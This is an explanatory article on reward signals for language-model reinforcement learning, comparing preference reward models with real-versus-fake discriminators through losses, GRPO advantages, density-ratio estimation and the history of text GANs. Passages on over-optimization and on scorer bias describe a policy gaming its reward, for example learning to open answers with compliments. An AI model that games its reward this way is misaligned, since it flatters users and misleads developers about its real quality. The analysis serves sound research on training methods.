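# Preference comparisons versus real-versus-fake labels as reward signals for language models

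## The two kinds of label and how a model learns from them

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then shapes how it answers. The model writes responses, each response receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics or code, a program can often produce the score by checking the answer. No program can do that for a story or a piece of advice, so developers train a second model to score those responses.

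That second model, the scorer, needs examples of better and worse text. A judge, human or machine, can read two of the language model's responses and pick the better one. Developers can also train the scorer without a judge, using text by people or a stronger model as the good ("real") examples and the language model's own output as the bad ("fake") ones. Both kinds of scorer learn to separate better text from worse, but only scores learned from judges' choices became the usual reward for training chat assistants. Scores learned from real-versus-fake labels have usually not worked as rewards, and have tended to stop distinguishing one response from another.

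### Policy, scorer and label

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *scorer* is any learned model that assigns a response a number as its reward. It is often a language model with an extra output layer that produces this number.

A *preference label* records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge finds better. A *preference reward model* is a scorer that learns from these labels. A *source label* records only whether a text is real, meaning written by a human or some other chosen demonstrator, or generated by the policy. The real texts are called *demonstrations*, and a scorer that learns from source labels is a *discriminator*.

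Source labels cost nothing beyond the demonstrations, and they are never wrong, because the developer knows where every text came from. Preference labels are expensive and noisy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected 5,000 human comparisons to teach a model a style of writing and 60,000 to teach it to summarize. When the researchers chose the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers even less often, 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Preference comparisons still won out over the discriminator, which suggests that clean labels are not what matters most.

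### The label and the loss are separate choices

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Write s(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the text with the favourable label (preferred, or real), y⁻ for the other text, and σ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two losses do most of the work in this field:

Cross-entropy loss: −log σ(s(x, y⁺)) − log(1 − σ(s(x, y⁻)))

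Bradley-Terry loss: −log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))

The cross-entropy loss, also used for ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, treats each text separately and pushes σ(s) towards 1 for favourable texts and towards 0 for the rest. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and models the chance that y⁺ beats y⁻ as the sigmoid of that gap. If y⁺ scores 2 and y⁻ scores 0, the Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.13 and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.82. Raising both scores by 10 leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but increases the cross-entropy loss to about 10, because the scorer now rates y⁻ as almost certainly good.

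Researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry loss with preferences and cross-entropy with source labels, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained discriminators with each loss on the same source labels. The same loss can also train scorers on different kinds of comparison. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four responses at a time, so they used a version of the Bradley-Terry loss for several candidates: the negative logarithm of a fraction, with exp(s) for the chosen response on top and the sum of exp(s) over all four below, where s is a response's score. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *GLARE*, a system that writes continuations of meeting transcripts. In the 2019 work, the favoured text was the one a person picked from four responses by a single model.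 In GLARE, it is what the people in the meeting really said next, and only the competing texts come from the model.

### How a score changes the policy

The method that most of the recent experiments use is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to one prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64, Chi and colleagues 8.
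2. The scorer gives each response a number.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each number and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
4. An update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

If four responses in a group score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding 100 to every score raises the mean by 100 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages stay the same.

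Most training runs also include a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward more the further the policy's distribution moves from a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety in the output and to keep the policy within the range of texts where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers judged only style.

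*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt makes no difference in any method that maximizes reward under a KL penalty, not just GRPO. The best policy for that objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The constant multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

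The rule applies only to the final reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the discriminator's output by 1 if a response passes a test and by 0 if it fails. Shifting the discriminator's output alone would therefore change the difference in reward between passing and failing.

The group used to compute advantages contains only the policy's own responses, not the demonstration, so the policy can learn only from differences among its own responses' scores. Suppose a discriminator scores the demonstration at 8 and every policy response at −3. Its loss is almost zero and it is close to perfect as a classifier, but every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

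### Informative and saturated scorers

A scorer's *within-prompt spread* is how much its scores differ among several policy responses to one prompt. A scorer is *informative* if these differences are larger than its noise and follow the quality the developer wants. *Saturation* occurs when a scorer no longer usefully separates the policy's responses.

The definition includes noise because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 yield practically the same advantages as 2, 1, 0 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a side effect, the same difference in score produces a larger advantage when a prompt's responses have similar scores. A group with nearly equal scores therefore still produces a full-sized update, whose direction may be mostly due to chance.

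Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that if noise can move each score by up to η, the order of the responses is guaranteed to stay the same only when the smallest gap between different scores exceeds 2η. With η at 0.1, the group with gaps of 1 keeps its order, while the group with gaps of 0.01 could come out in any order. They also prove that the error in the advantages grows as the spread of scores shrinks. The Bradley-Terry loss on source labels does nothing to preserve that spread, because for a given demonstration score and a given average policy score, the loss is lowest when all the policy's responses score the same.

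A discriminator can approach saturation in two opposite ways. It may recognize the policy's text so easily that every response gets the same low score, or the policy may come to resemble the demonstrations so closely that the discriminator can't tell them apart. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, accept the second outcome as built into the method. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which anchored its reward to expert human writing, reports that its scorer ended up unable to separate the human texts from the generator's. Neither condition alone proves saturation, because a discriminator that recognizes the policy's text every time might still score the policy's better responses above its worse ones.

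Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator given raw text can rely on any statistical difference between model and human writing, such as verbosity or formatting, so its scores may vary widely within a group without tracking anything a reader would value. The scores also shift with the policy, since the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrations from whatever the policy currently writes. Huang and colleagues therefore caution against reading GLARE's score as a measure of quality independent of the policy.

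### Two lineages

The discriminator came from image generation. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data, and each trains against the other. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient, which is impossible when the output is a sequence of separate words. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by treating the text generator as a policy and the discriminator's score for a finished sequence as its reward. Variants followed in 2017, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) found that ordinary training to maximize the likelihood of real text did better. Preference learning took off in 2017 with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* by Paul Christiano and colleagues,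 who worked in simulated environments. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language in 2019, using GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters.

### What counts as real

In the GAN papers, "real" generally meant human-written text from a corpus. In several recent studies, it means the output of a stronger model. Chi and colleagues work on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and they can obtain only the teacher's text. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) reuse the same teacher responses in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. Wiliński and colleagues have "imitating humans" in their title, but they report that their demonstrations came from prompted frontier models.

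| Study | Loss on the source labels | Source of the "real" text |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Bradley-Terry; cross-entropy as a comparison | GPT-5-Chat in the main experiments |
| Ma and colleagues | Bradley-Terry | GPT-5 Chat |
| Cui and colleagues | Bradley-Terry, plus a term that maintains spread | GPT-5-Chat and other teacher models |
| Wiliński and colleagues | Cross-entropy | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 |
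| Damani and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Human bug fixes and Reddit stories, in two of three tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Bradley-Terry extended to several candidates | Transcripts of real meetings |

In the distillation studies, the "real" answer is usually also the better one, because GPT-5 writes better answers than a student with 3 or 7 billion parameters on almost any prompt. That may not hold for human text, since a Reddit story can be unmistakably human and still be weak. The distillation studies are good evidence about source labels themselves, but only indirect evidence about human-written text.

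### Three explanations and four disputes

One explanation is that the two labels compare different things. A judge who compares two responses from the same policy provides the kind of difference used to compute advantages, while a real-versus-fake label compares the policy's responses with text from another source.

A competing explanation is that the evidence is dated. The text GANs of 2016 and 2017 typically used small recurrent networks, and a discriminator's score might work well enough as a reward with better pretrained models.

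The remaining explanation is that preference scores are less durable than they look. If a language model is trained long enough against a fixed preference reward model, its score keeps rising while its true quality falls, which is called *over-optimization*. According to this explanation, the KL penalty and regular batches of fresh comparisons have hidden the problem.

All three could be partly right. They lead to different expectations on four points:

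- whether a discriminator can rank several outputs of the same model, or can only tell that model from the demonstrator;
- whether the advantage of preference training comes from the pairwise loss, which works with either label, or from the pairwise judgement, which only a judge can supply;
- whether retraining a scorer on the policy's newest outputs keeps it informative, and whether this works equally well for both kinds of label;
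- how far each signal can improve a model, given that a discriminator rewards resemblance to the demonstrations while a judge can prefer a response that is better than any of them.

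## The view that the label makes the difference

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt. All four get the same source label, "generated", however good they are. A judge who compares each pair gives six preference labels that depend on which responses are better. GRPO computes its advantages from the differences among these responses. On this view, only the preference labels carry information about those differences.

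A discriminator can rely on stylistic features unrelated to quality. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, argue that preference data avoid this problem because the same model usually wrote both responses. Features that all its responses share can't help predict which of the two the judge will pick.

With unlimited data, a discriminator would give different scores to different policy responses, so it is not literally true that source labels carry no information about the differences between those responses. How much of the argument holds depends on what each scorer converges to and how close it gets with the data developers have.

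### What a scorer learns from preferences

Assume that the judge has a utility u(x, y) for each response and picks y over y′ with probability σ(u(x, y) − u(x, y′)). This is the Bradley-Terry model, taken as a description of the judge. Let p be that probability for one pair, and let d be the difference between the scorer's two scores. The expected loss on the pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

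Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(d) = p, which means that d equals the difference in utility. When every pair is at its own minimum, the scores are

s(x, y) = u(x, y) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for all responses to the prompt and drops out of the advantages.

This result doesn't depend on the policy. The policy determines how often each pair comes up, which changes the pair's weight in the total loss but not where the loss reaches its minimum. If the policy improves and the developer collects new pairs from it, the target is still u.

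The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- the judge's choices follow a single, stable utility in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes;
- the scorer is flexible enough to represent that utility;
- there is enough data to find the minimum;
- the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others. If the judge only ever compares short answers with short ones and long with long, nothing fixes the level of the short answers against the long ones.

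Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine what happens when the judge's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average mismatch between the judge's real choice probabilities and those that the scores imply. The average is taken over the pairs in the data, so a scorer that can't fit every pair will fit the common ones best. The result therefore depends on the policy that supplied the pairs. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 0.028 when the choices followed the model and 0.066 when they didn't.

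The source of the pairs also matters when data is limited. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same simple scorer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, then tested all four scorers on prompts and responses from one of them, UltraFeedback. The scorer trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the one trained on HH-RLHF, where many comparisons concern safety. The target is the same whatever policy supplied the pairs, but a scorer trained on a few thousand pairs can be some way from that target on text unlike those pairs.

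### What a scorer learns from source labels

Write τ(y) for the probability of a response under the demonstrations and π(y) for its probability under the policy, for a given prompt. With equal numbers of demonstrations and policy responses, each possible response contributes to the cross-entropy loss in proportion to

−τ(y) log σ(s) − π(y) log(1 − σ(s))

This is lowest when σ(s) = τ(y) / (τ(y) + π(y)), or equivalently when

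s(x, y) = log(τ(y) / π(y))

The quantity on the right is the *log-density ratio*, the logarithm of how many times more likely the response is under the demonstrations than under the policy.

Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss also gives the log-density ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. Ma and colleagues prove this for a finite set of responses that all have some chance of appearing in both sources. For two responses i and j, the demonstration is i and the policy's response is j with probability τ(i)π(j), and the reverse happens with probability τ(j)π(i). The odds that i beats j are the first probability divided by the second. The gap between their scores that minimizes the loss is the logarithm of those odds, which equals the difference between their log-density ratios. This is the same calculation used above for the judge, with the frequencies of the two sources in place of the judge's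 choices.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the formula with two responses, A and B. The demonstrator writes A 80% of the time and the policy writes it 20%. A then appears as the winner against B with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and as the loser with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds are 16 to 1, so the discriminator scores A higher by log 16, about 2.77. The table extends the example to policies that write A more often, and adds a judge who picks A over B 80% of the time.

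| Policy's share of A | A's lead over B, from source labels | A's lead over B, from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 90% | −0.81 | 1.39 |

A discriminator's score measures how much less often the policy produces a response than the demonstrator does. When the policy matches the demonstrator, all responses get the same score. When the policy produces A too often, B earns the higher reward, although the judge still prefers A. The score therefore reflects quality only while the policy produces good responses too rarely.

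Sun and van der Schaar show that training a policy on the log-odds of an ideal discriminator minimizes the policy's KL divergence from the demonstrations. Training for imitation should therefore stop changing the policy once it matches them. A preference reward has no such stopping point, so without a KL penalty or some other limit, it would push the policy to write A every time.

The top row of the table counts against the view that the label makes the difference. When the policy is far from the demonstrator, an ideal discriminator separates A from B more widely than the preference scorer does. So if source labels fail early in training, it must be because actual discriminators are far from ideal.

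### Why the loss favours equal scores

One reason is the result of Cui and colleagues mentioned earlier: for a given demonstration score and a given average policy score, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all the policy's responses score the same. The proof takes a few lines. Let t be the demonstration's score and r₁ to r_N the scores of N policy responses. The loss for the prompt is the average of φ(rᵢ), where

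φ(r) = log(1 + exp(r − t))

The second derivative of φ is σ(r − t) σ(t − r), which is always positive, so φ curves upward everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the average of φ at several points is therefore at least φ at their average, with equality only if the points coincide. If m is the mean of the policy's scores, the loss is at least log(1 + exp(m − t)), and it equals that value only when every rᵢ equals m.

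For example, suppose the demonstration scores 3 and the policy's four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The loss is about 0.127. If all four responses instead score 0.5, their mean, the loss falls to about 0.079, even though the scorer no longer distinguishes between them. The cross-entropy loss behaves the same way because its term for policy text, log(1 + exp(r)), is the same curve with t set to zero.

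A preference comparison between two policy responses has the opposite effect, because the scorer's loss is higher when it fails to separate them. If the judge picks one of them 75% of the time, the expected loss is 0.693 when their scores are equal and falls to 0.562 when that response's score is higher by log 3, about 1.1.

The loss has its optimum at a gap of 2.77 in the example with A and B, but at equal scores in the proposition, because the proposition holds the demonstration's score fixed. Over the whole dataset, A is often the demonstration as well as a policy response, so raising A's score also raises the demonstration's score in most comparisons. Cui and colleagues fix the demonstration's score and look at one prompt's group, where the policy's responses appear only as losers. Each comparison pushes one of them down, and nothing in the group indicates that any of them deserves a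 higher score than the others.

So any difference in how the scorer rates the policy's responses has to come from their overlap with the demonstrations. In the two-response example, both sources write the same response, A. Two sources almost never produce the same 500-word answer, so with real text the overlap consists of shared features. If demonstrations tend to give a worked example and only some policy responses do, a scorer that has learned to reward worked examples will rate those responses higher. It will reward a shared formatting habit in the same way. A preference label doesn't require overlap with demonstrations, because the judge compares the policy's responses directly.

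Cui and colleagues describe a pressure towards equal scores that nothing in the loss opposes within the group. They do not claim that the scores must collapse, because the demonstration's score and the policy's average both move during training. In a toy version of the problem, they shrank the spread of a group's scores without changing their order. The loss stayed the same or fell, but noise could more easily change the ranking. Their real training runs also produced some groups with very little spread.

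### Why a near-perfect classifier estimates the ratio badly

The other reason discriminators fall short of the ideal is statistical. A classifier can label almost every text correctly and still estimate the density ratio badly. Suppose its score for a policy response is −7 when the true log-ratio is −12. Correcting the score would reduce the cross-entropy loss on that response from about 0.0009 to about 0.000006, which barely improves the training objective.

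Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the *density-chasm problem*. In their experiments, classifiers typically estimated the ratio well when the KL divergence between the two distributions was below about 20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) and were often severely inaccurate above that. One test used two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other, and a classifier with a single adjustable parameter. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, even though some value of the parameter gave the correct ratio and a simple search could find the minimum of the loss. A shortage of samples in the region between the two distributions was therefore enough to cause the failure. Over the range tested, the error shrank only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

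Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) give a second, plainer example of the mechanism in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, using two bell curves of width 1, centred on m and −m. The true log-ratio at a point x is 2mx, so a logistic regression should learn a slope of 2m. If every sample from the right-hand curve is positive and every sample from the left-hand curve is negative, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the estimate grows without limit. Only samples on the wrong side of zero can prevent this, and the number of samples needed to see one grows exponentially with m². At m = 5, where the correct slope is 10, their formula gives at least a 92% chance that 10,000 samples from each curve will include none on the wrong side.

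Two distributions over long text can easily be this far apart. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token (a word or piece of a word), so a small difference in style that averages 0.1 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 500 tokens. The threshold of 20 nats comes from Rhodes and colleagues' test problems and may not apply exactly to language models.

In the example with two bell curves, this may not harm the reward, because a slope that is far too steep still puts the points in the right order and GRPO divides out the scale. With many features, it can cause trouble. Two distant sources then differ in many ways at once, so many combinations of features separate them perfectly. The loss is nearly the same for all these combinations, but they can rank the policy's own responses quite differently.

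The proposed remedies all make the classification harder. Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate distributions between the two sources, estimate the ratio at each small step, and multiply the results. Choi and colleagues first pass both sets of samples through an invertible model that brings them closer together and leaves the ratio unchanged. However, *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) points out that the samples being scored may be far from some of a chain's intermediate distributions, which makes the estimates unreliable again.

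Researchers working on language models use rougher methods for the same purpose. Damani and colleagues train their discriminator only on policy responses that have passed the correctness test, so that it can't succeed just by separating human answers from obviously wrong ones. Wiliński and colleagues restrict the discriminator's input to features the developer chooses. This deliberately discards part of the log-density ratio, including, if the developer chooses well, the part that reflects only style.

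### Three causes of saturation

A discriminator can stop separating the policy's responses for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

If the developer uses the probability σ(s) as the reward, useful differences between the discriminator's raw scores can shrink. Raw scores of −7 and −5 become 0.0009 and 0.0067, so a gap of 2 becomes a gap of 0.006. The order stays the same, and GRPO's standardization can restore most of the difference. The difference may still be lost if the developer adds other rewards on a larger scale, or if the spread is small compared with the constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

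Changing the formula fixes this. Sun and van der Schaar use the raw score s, which is the log-odds that the text is real and doesn't flatten at either end. Wiliński and colleagues use log σ(s), which is almost equal to s when s is very negative and flattens only for responses that already look like demonstrations. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends a bounded version of the density ratio for comparing generative models, because it is easier to estimate where the two distributions hardly overlap. This version equals twice the discriminator's probability. It may be the better choice for evaluation, but as a reward it would flatten at both ends.

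When the two distributions are too far apart (the density chasm problem), the differences among the discriminator's scores for the policy's text are mostly estimation error. No formula applied to the scores can fix this, because they don't contain the information needed. The developer has to bring the distributions closer together or restrict what the discriminator sees.

When the model's responses already follow the same distribution as the demonstrator's, the true log-density ratio is zero for every response, so the correct discriminator gives them all the same score. A larger discriminator or more data would not change this. Training is finished if the developer wanted a copy of the demonstrator, but improving on the demonstrator requires a different source of reward.

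AUC, a standard measure, is the chance that a scorer ranks a random demonstration above a random policy response. It is close to 1 when the two distributions are too far apart and close to 0.5, the level of guessing, when they match. It can't detect whether converting scores into probabilities has squashed them, because the conversion doesn't change their order.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes four responses with utilities of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and a preference reward model has learned these utilities exactly. A discriminator classifies all four as the policy's with near certainty. Its log-odds that each response is real are close to −7 and vary over a range of 0.1 because of noise alone.

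| Response | Preference score | Advantage | Discriminator log-odds | As a probability | Advantage from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.34 | −6.95 | 0.00096 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −7.01 | 0.00090 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | −7.05 | 0.00087 | −1.39 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.34 | −6.99 | 0.00092 | 0.28 |

The standard deviation is 0.559 for the preference scores and 0.036 for the discriminator's log-odds. After standardization, the two sets of advantages are equally large, since the squares of the four advantages add up to 4 in both sets. With the discriminator, the worst response gets the highest advantage and the second-best response gets the lowest.

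With noise of the same size, the preference scores would be 0.05, 0.49, 0.95 and 1.51, still in the right order. The discriminator's problem is that its scores differ only by noise.

Using probabilities as the reward would give almost the same advantages as the log-odds, unless the constant added to the standard deviation is large enough to change them noticeably. The standard deviation of the probabilities is about 0.00003, so a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the advantages to about a quarter of their size, which would be a benefit here.

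*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in recommendation systems. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for GRPO's estimate of the policy update, which is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Other things being equal, this minimum would differ by a factor of about 240 between the two groups in the table.

A developer can limit the damage from a saturated scorer by changing the normalization, though this can't make the scores informative. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would keep the advantages in the discriminator's group small whenever rewards for other prompts vary more. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

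Noise that varies at random from prompt to prompt tends to cancel out over many updates and mainly wastes computation. But a trained scorer is a fixed function between updates, so its errors can be systematic. If it slightly overrates responses that open with a compliment, standardization turns that preference into full-sized advantages on every prompt, and the policy will learn to open with compliments.

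The example assumes that all of the 0.1 is noise. If real differences in quality had moved the log-odds by 0.5 from one response to the next, the discriminator would have ranked the four responses correctly, even with the same average log-odds of −7.

### How much a comparison can teach

The same contrast appears in how much a scorer can learn from each label. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses which pairs to show a judge using Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For a simple Bradley-Terry scorer that gives the first response a probability p of winning, the Fisher information from one comparison is p(1 − p) times a term that grows with the square of the difference between the two responses' features.

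A preference comparison between two policy responses of somewhat different quality might have p = 0.75, so p(1 − p) = 0.1875. A comparison between a demonstration and an easily recognized policy response might have p = 0.999, so p(1 − p) is about 0.001. If the features differ by the same amount in both cases, the preference comparison is roughly 188 times as informative.

Texts from two sources tend to differ more than two texts from one model, and features that differ about 14 times as much would make up the whole deficit. Source labels are also nearly free, so a developer can collect far more of them. The better objection to source labels is that the scorer mostly learns about the features that distinguish a demonstration from a policy response. The policy's own responses may hardly vary in those features, so even a million such comparisons can leave the order of those responses undetermined.

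The factor p(1 − p) is also the curvature that the proof by Jensen's inequality relied on. As the gap between demonstration and policy widens, this curvature shrinks towards zero, and so does the pressure towards equal scores. At a gap of 7, giving four responses the spread of the preference scores in the table would raise the loss by only about 0.00014. The two obstacles therefore apply at different distances. The loss pushes the policy's scores together when the sources are moderately far apart, but leaves them almost unconstrained when the sources are very far apart. The scores then depend mostly on the scorer's starting point and on chance during training.

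Preferences lose their value in the same way if the comparisons are too easy. A judge who only compares excellent answers with gibberish gives labels about as uninformative as source labels. Pukdee and colleagues varied the losing responses in a synthetic dataset from very poor to nearly as good as possible. The links between responses were weaker at both extremes, and weak links were consistently associated with low accuracy.

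### Source labels without the distance

If distance between the sources is the problem, source labels should work when the two sources are close. Sun and van der Schaar tested this. They had GPT-4 write demonstrations for two tasks, giving harmless and giving helpful answers, and fine-tuned a small model on them: GPT-2 for the harmless task and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for the helpful one. They then trained scorers on four kinds of pair:

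- the original model's responses against GPT-4's demonstrations;
- the fine-tuned model's responses against the demonstrations;
- the original model's responses against the fine-tuned model's, with the fine-tuned ones as the favoured texts;
- ordinary human preference pairs.

Each scorer picked the best of several responses by the fine-tuned model, and other published reward models judged the picks. Of the three scorers that used source labels, the one that compared the two versions of the small model did best. It was also competitive with the scorer based on human preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, its picks won 42% of the time and lost 23% against the preference scorer's on the harmless task, and won 32% and lost 38% on the helpful task.

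Sun and van der Schaar's explanation is that the two versions share the same habits, so they differ mainly in what fine-tuning improved. If so, the label is in effect a quality label. The evidence is limited to two small models and to choosing among finished responses, which is a much less demanding test of a scorer than reinforcement learning.

The result still narrows the argument. No judge compared the responses in those pairs, and every response by the fine-tuned model carried the same label. The proof by Jensen's inequality applies there too, so with the original model's score fixed, the loss is lowest when all the fine-tuned model's responses score the same. The scorer ranked those responses usefully anyway, because the two models' responses overlapped and differed mostly in the quality that the developers wanted. Giving every policy response the same label makes useful ranking harder,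 but prevents it only when the demonstrations are very different from the policy's responses, as they are when people or much stronger models write them.

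## The view that early systems were too weak

A policy's responses can be far from the demonstrations simply because the policy writes badly, as was the case in 2016 and 2017, when researchers began training text generators against discriminators. SeqGAN's generator was a small recurrent network that learned to write from 10,000 to 16,000 short texts. Ziegler and colleagues started their preference training from GPT-2, which could already write fluent English. Real-versus-fake labels and preference comparisons were therefore tried on very different kinds of system, and the discriminator's failures may have had little to do with the real-versus-fake label.

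Proponents of this view argue that models learn slowly from reinforcement learning because each finished text yields a single number. That may be enough to adjust a model that already writes well, but it is very little for a small network still learning to form sentences. Adversarial training would then work best as a last phase, after the model has gained most of its skill from ordinary training on real text. Proponents also cite image GANs, which had a reputation for instability but trained more reliably once researchers scaled them up.

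### How SeqGAN worked

SeqGAN's discriminator could score only finished texts, so Yu and colleagues needed a way to assign credit to single words. Their procedure had six steps:

1. Train the generator to maximize the likelihood of real text.
2. Let it write a set of texts, and train the discriminator with the cross-entropy loss to tell them from real ones.
3. Let the generator write a new text. For each word, go back to that point and let the generator finish the text several times. The discriminator's average probability that these versions are real is the word's reward. The last word's reward is the probability for the text itself.
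4. Update the generator, weighting each word by its reward.
5. Let the generator write a fresh set of fakes, as many as there are real texts, and train the discriminator again.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the results settle.

Step 3 is expensive. With ten completions per word, a text of 20 words needs 191 scores from the discriminator.

Step 4 uses the discriminator's raw probability, without GRPO's standardization. If every text has a probability near 0.001, SeqGAN's updates are about a thousandth of the size they would be at a probability of 1, and training stalls. GRPO would make full-sized but mostly random updates from the same scores. Better reinforcement learning therefore changes how training fails here, but it doesn't fix the saturation.

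The first results looked good. Yu and colleagues mixed 20 real Chinese poems with 20 by SeqGAN and 20 by a generator trained only to maximize likelihood, and asked 70 experts which a human had written. The experts attributed 60% of the real poems to humans, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the other generator's.

Training was fragile, though. When the generator took many steps between updates of the discriminator, the reward gradually became misleading. The opposite problem appeared when Yu and colleagues cut the generator's initial training to 20 epochs (passes through the data), far too few for it to converge. The discriminator then recognized the generated text with high confidence, and almost everything the generator tried earned the same low reward. The paper that introduced discriminator rewards for text already described this saturation and attributed it to a poorly trained generator.

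### Discriminators that were too accurate

A few months later, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explained why a better discriminator can make a worse teacher. They considered generators that learn from the discriminator's gradient, as image generators do, and data whose real and generated versions hardly overlap. A perfect discriminator then exists, and it is flat around almost every generated sample, so no small change to a sample improves its score. If the actual discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, in both its values and its slopes, the generator's gradient is smaller than

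Mε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches perfection.

"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) describes an experiment that froze an image generator at three stages of training and trained a new discriminator from scratch against each version. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even against the best-trained generator. In the best case, the generator's gradient had fallen by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps of discriminator training.

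Many GANs instead train the generator to minimize −log D, where D is the discriminator's probability that a sample is real. This stops the gradient from vanishing, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that the gradient then grew large and erratic. They proved that if the discriminator's remaining errors are purely random, the updates have no preferred direction.

The theorem applies to text only by analogy, because SeqGAN uses the discriminator's scores and not its gradient. A language model also gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in principle its output always overlaps with real text and no discriminator can be perfect. But the same mechanism still applies. If the discriminator gives nearly the same score to everything the generator writes, the generator has almost nothing to learn from.

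Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, trained generators to write product reviews and film dialogue. A simple classifier could identify the generated text with almost 99% accuracy, so most of that text received a reward near zero. Rewards also bunched together at the top of the scale. In their illustration, a fairly novel sentence scores 0.997 and an extremely novel one 0.998.

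Squashing scores into probabilities explains at least the second case. Converted back to log-odds, 0.997 and 0.998 become 5.81 and 6.21, a gap of 0.4 rather than 0.001. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the squashing also masked real differences among the scores near zero or whether those scores differed only by noise.

To fix this, Xu and colleagues replaced the classifier with a language model and rewarded text to which this model assigned low probability. They trained it to assign low probability to real text and high probability to the generator's usual phrases. Human raters ranked the systems from best to worst. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the new system's average rank was 1.51, compared with 1.89 for likelihood training and 2.12 for SeqGAN. The new system also rewarded individual words, so replacing the classifier may not explain the whole gain.

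Their data count against one simple version of this view, that early systems had too little training data. The largest review dataset had 1.4 million training examples, about a hundred times as many as SeqGAN's, and the classifier's rewards still saturated. But the generator was a small recurrent network without pretraining.

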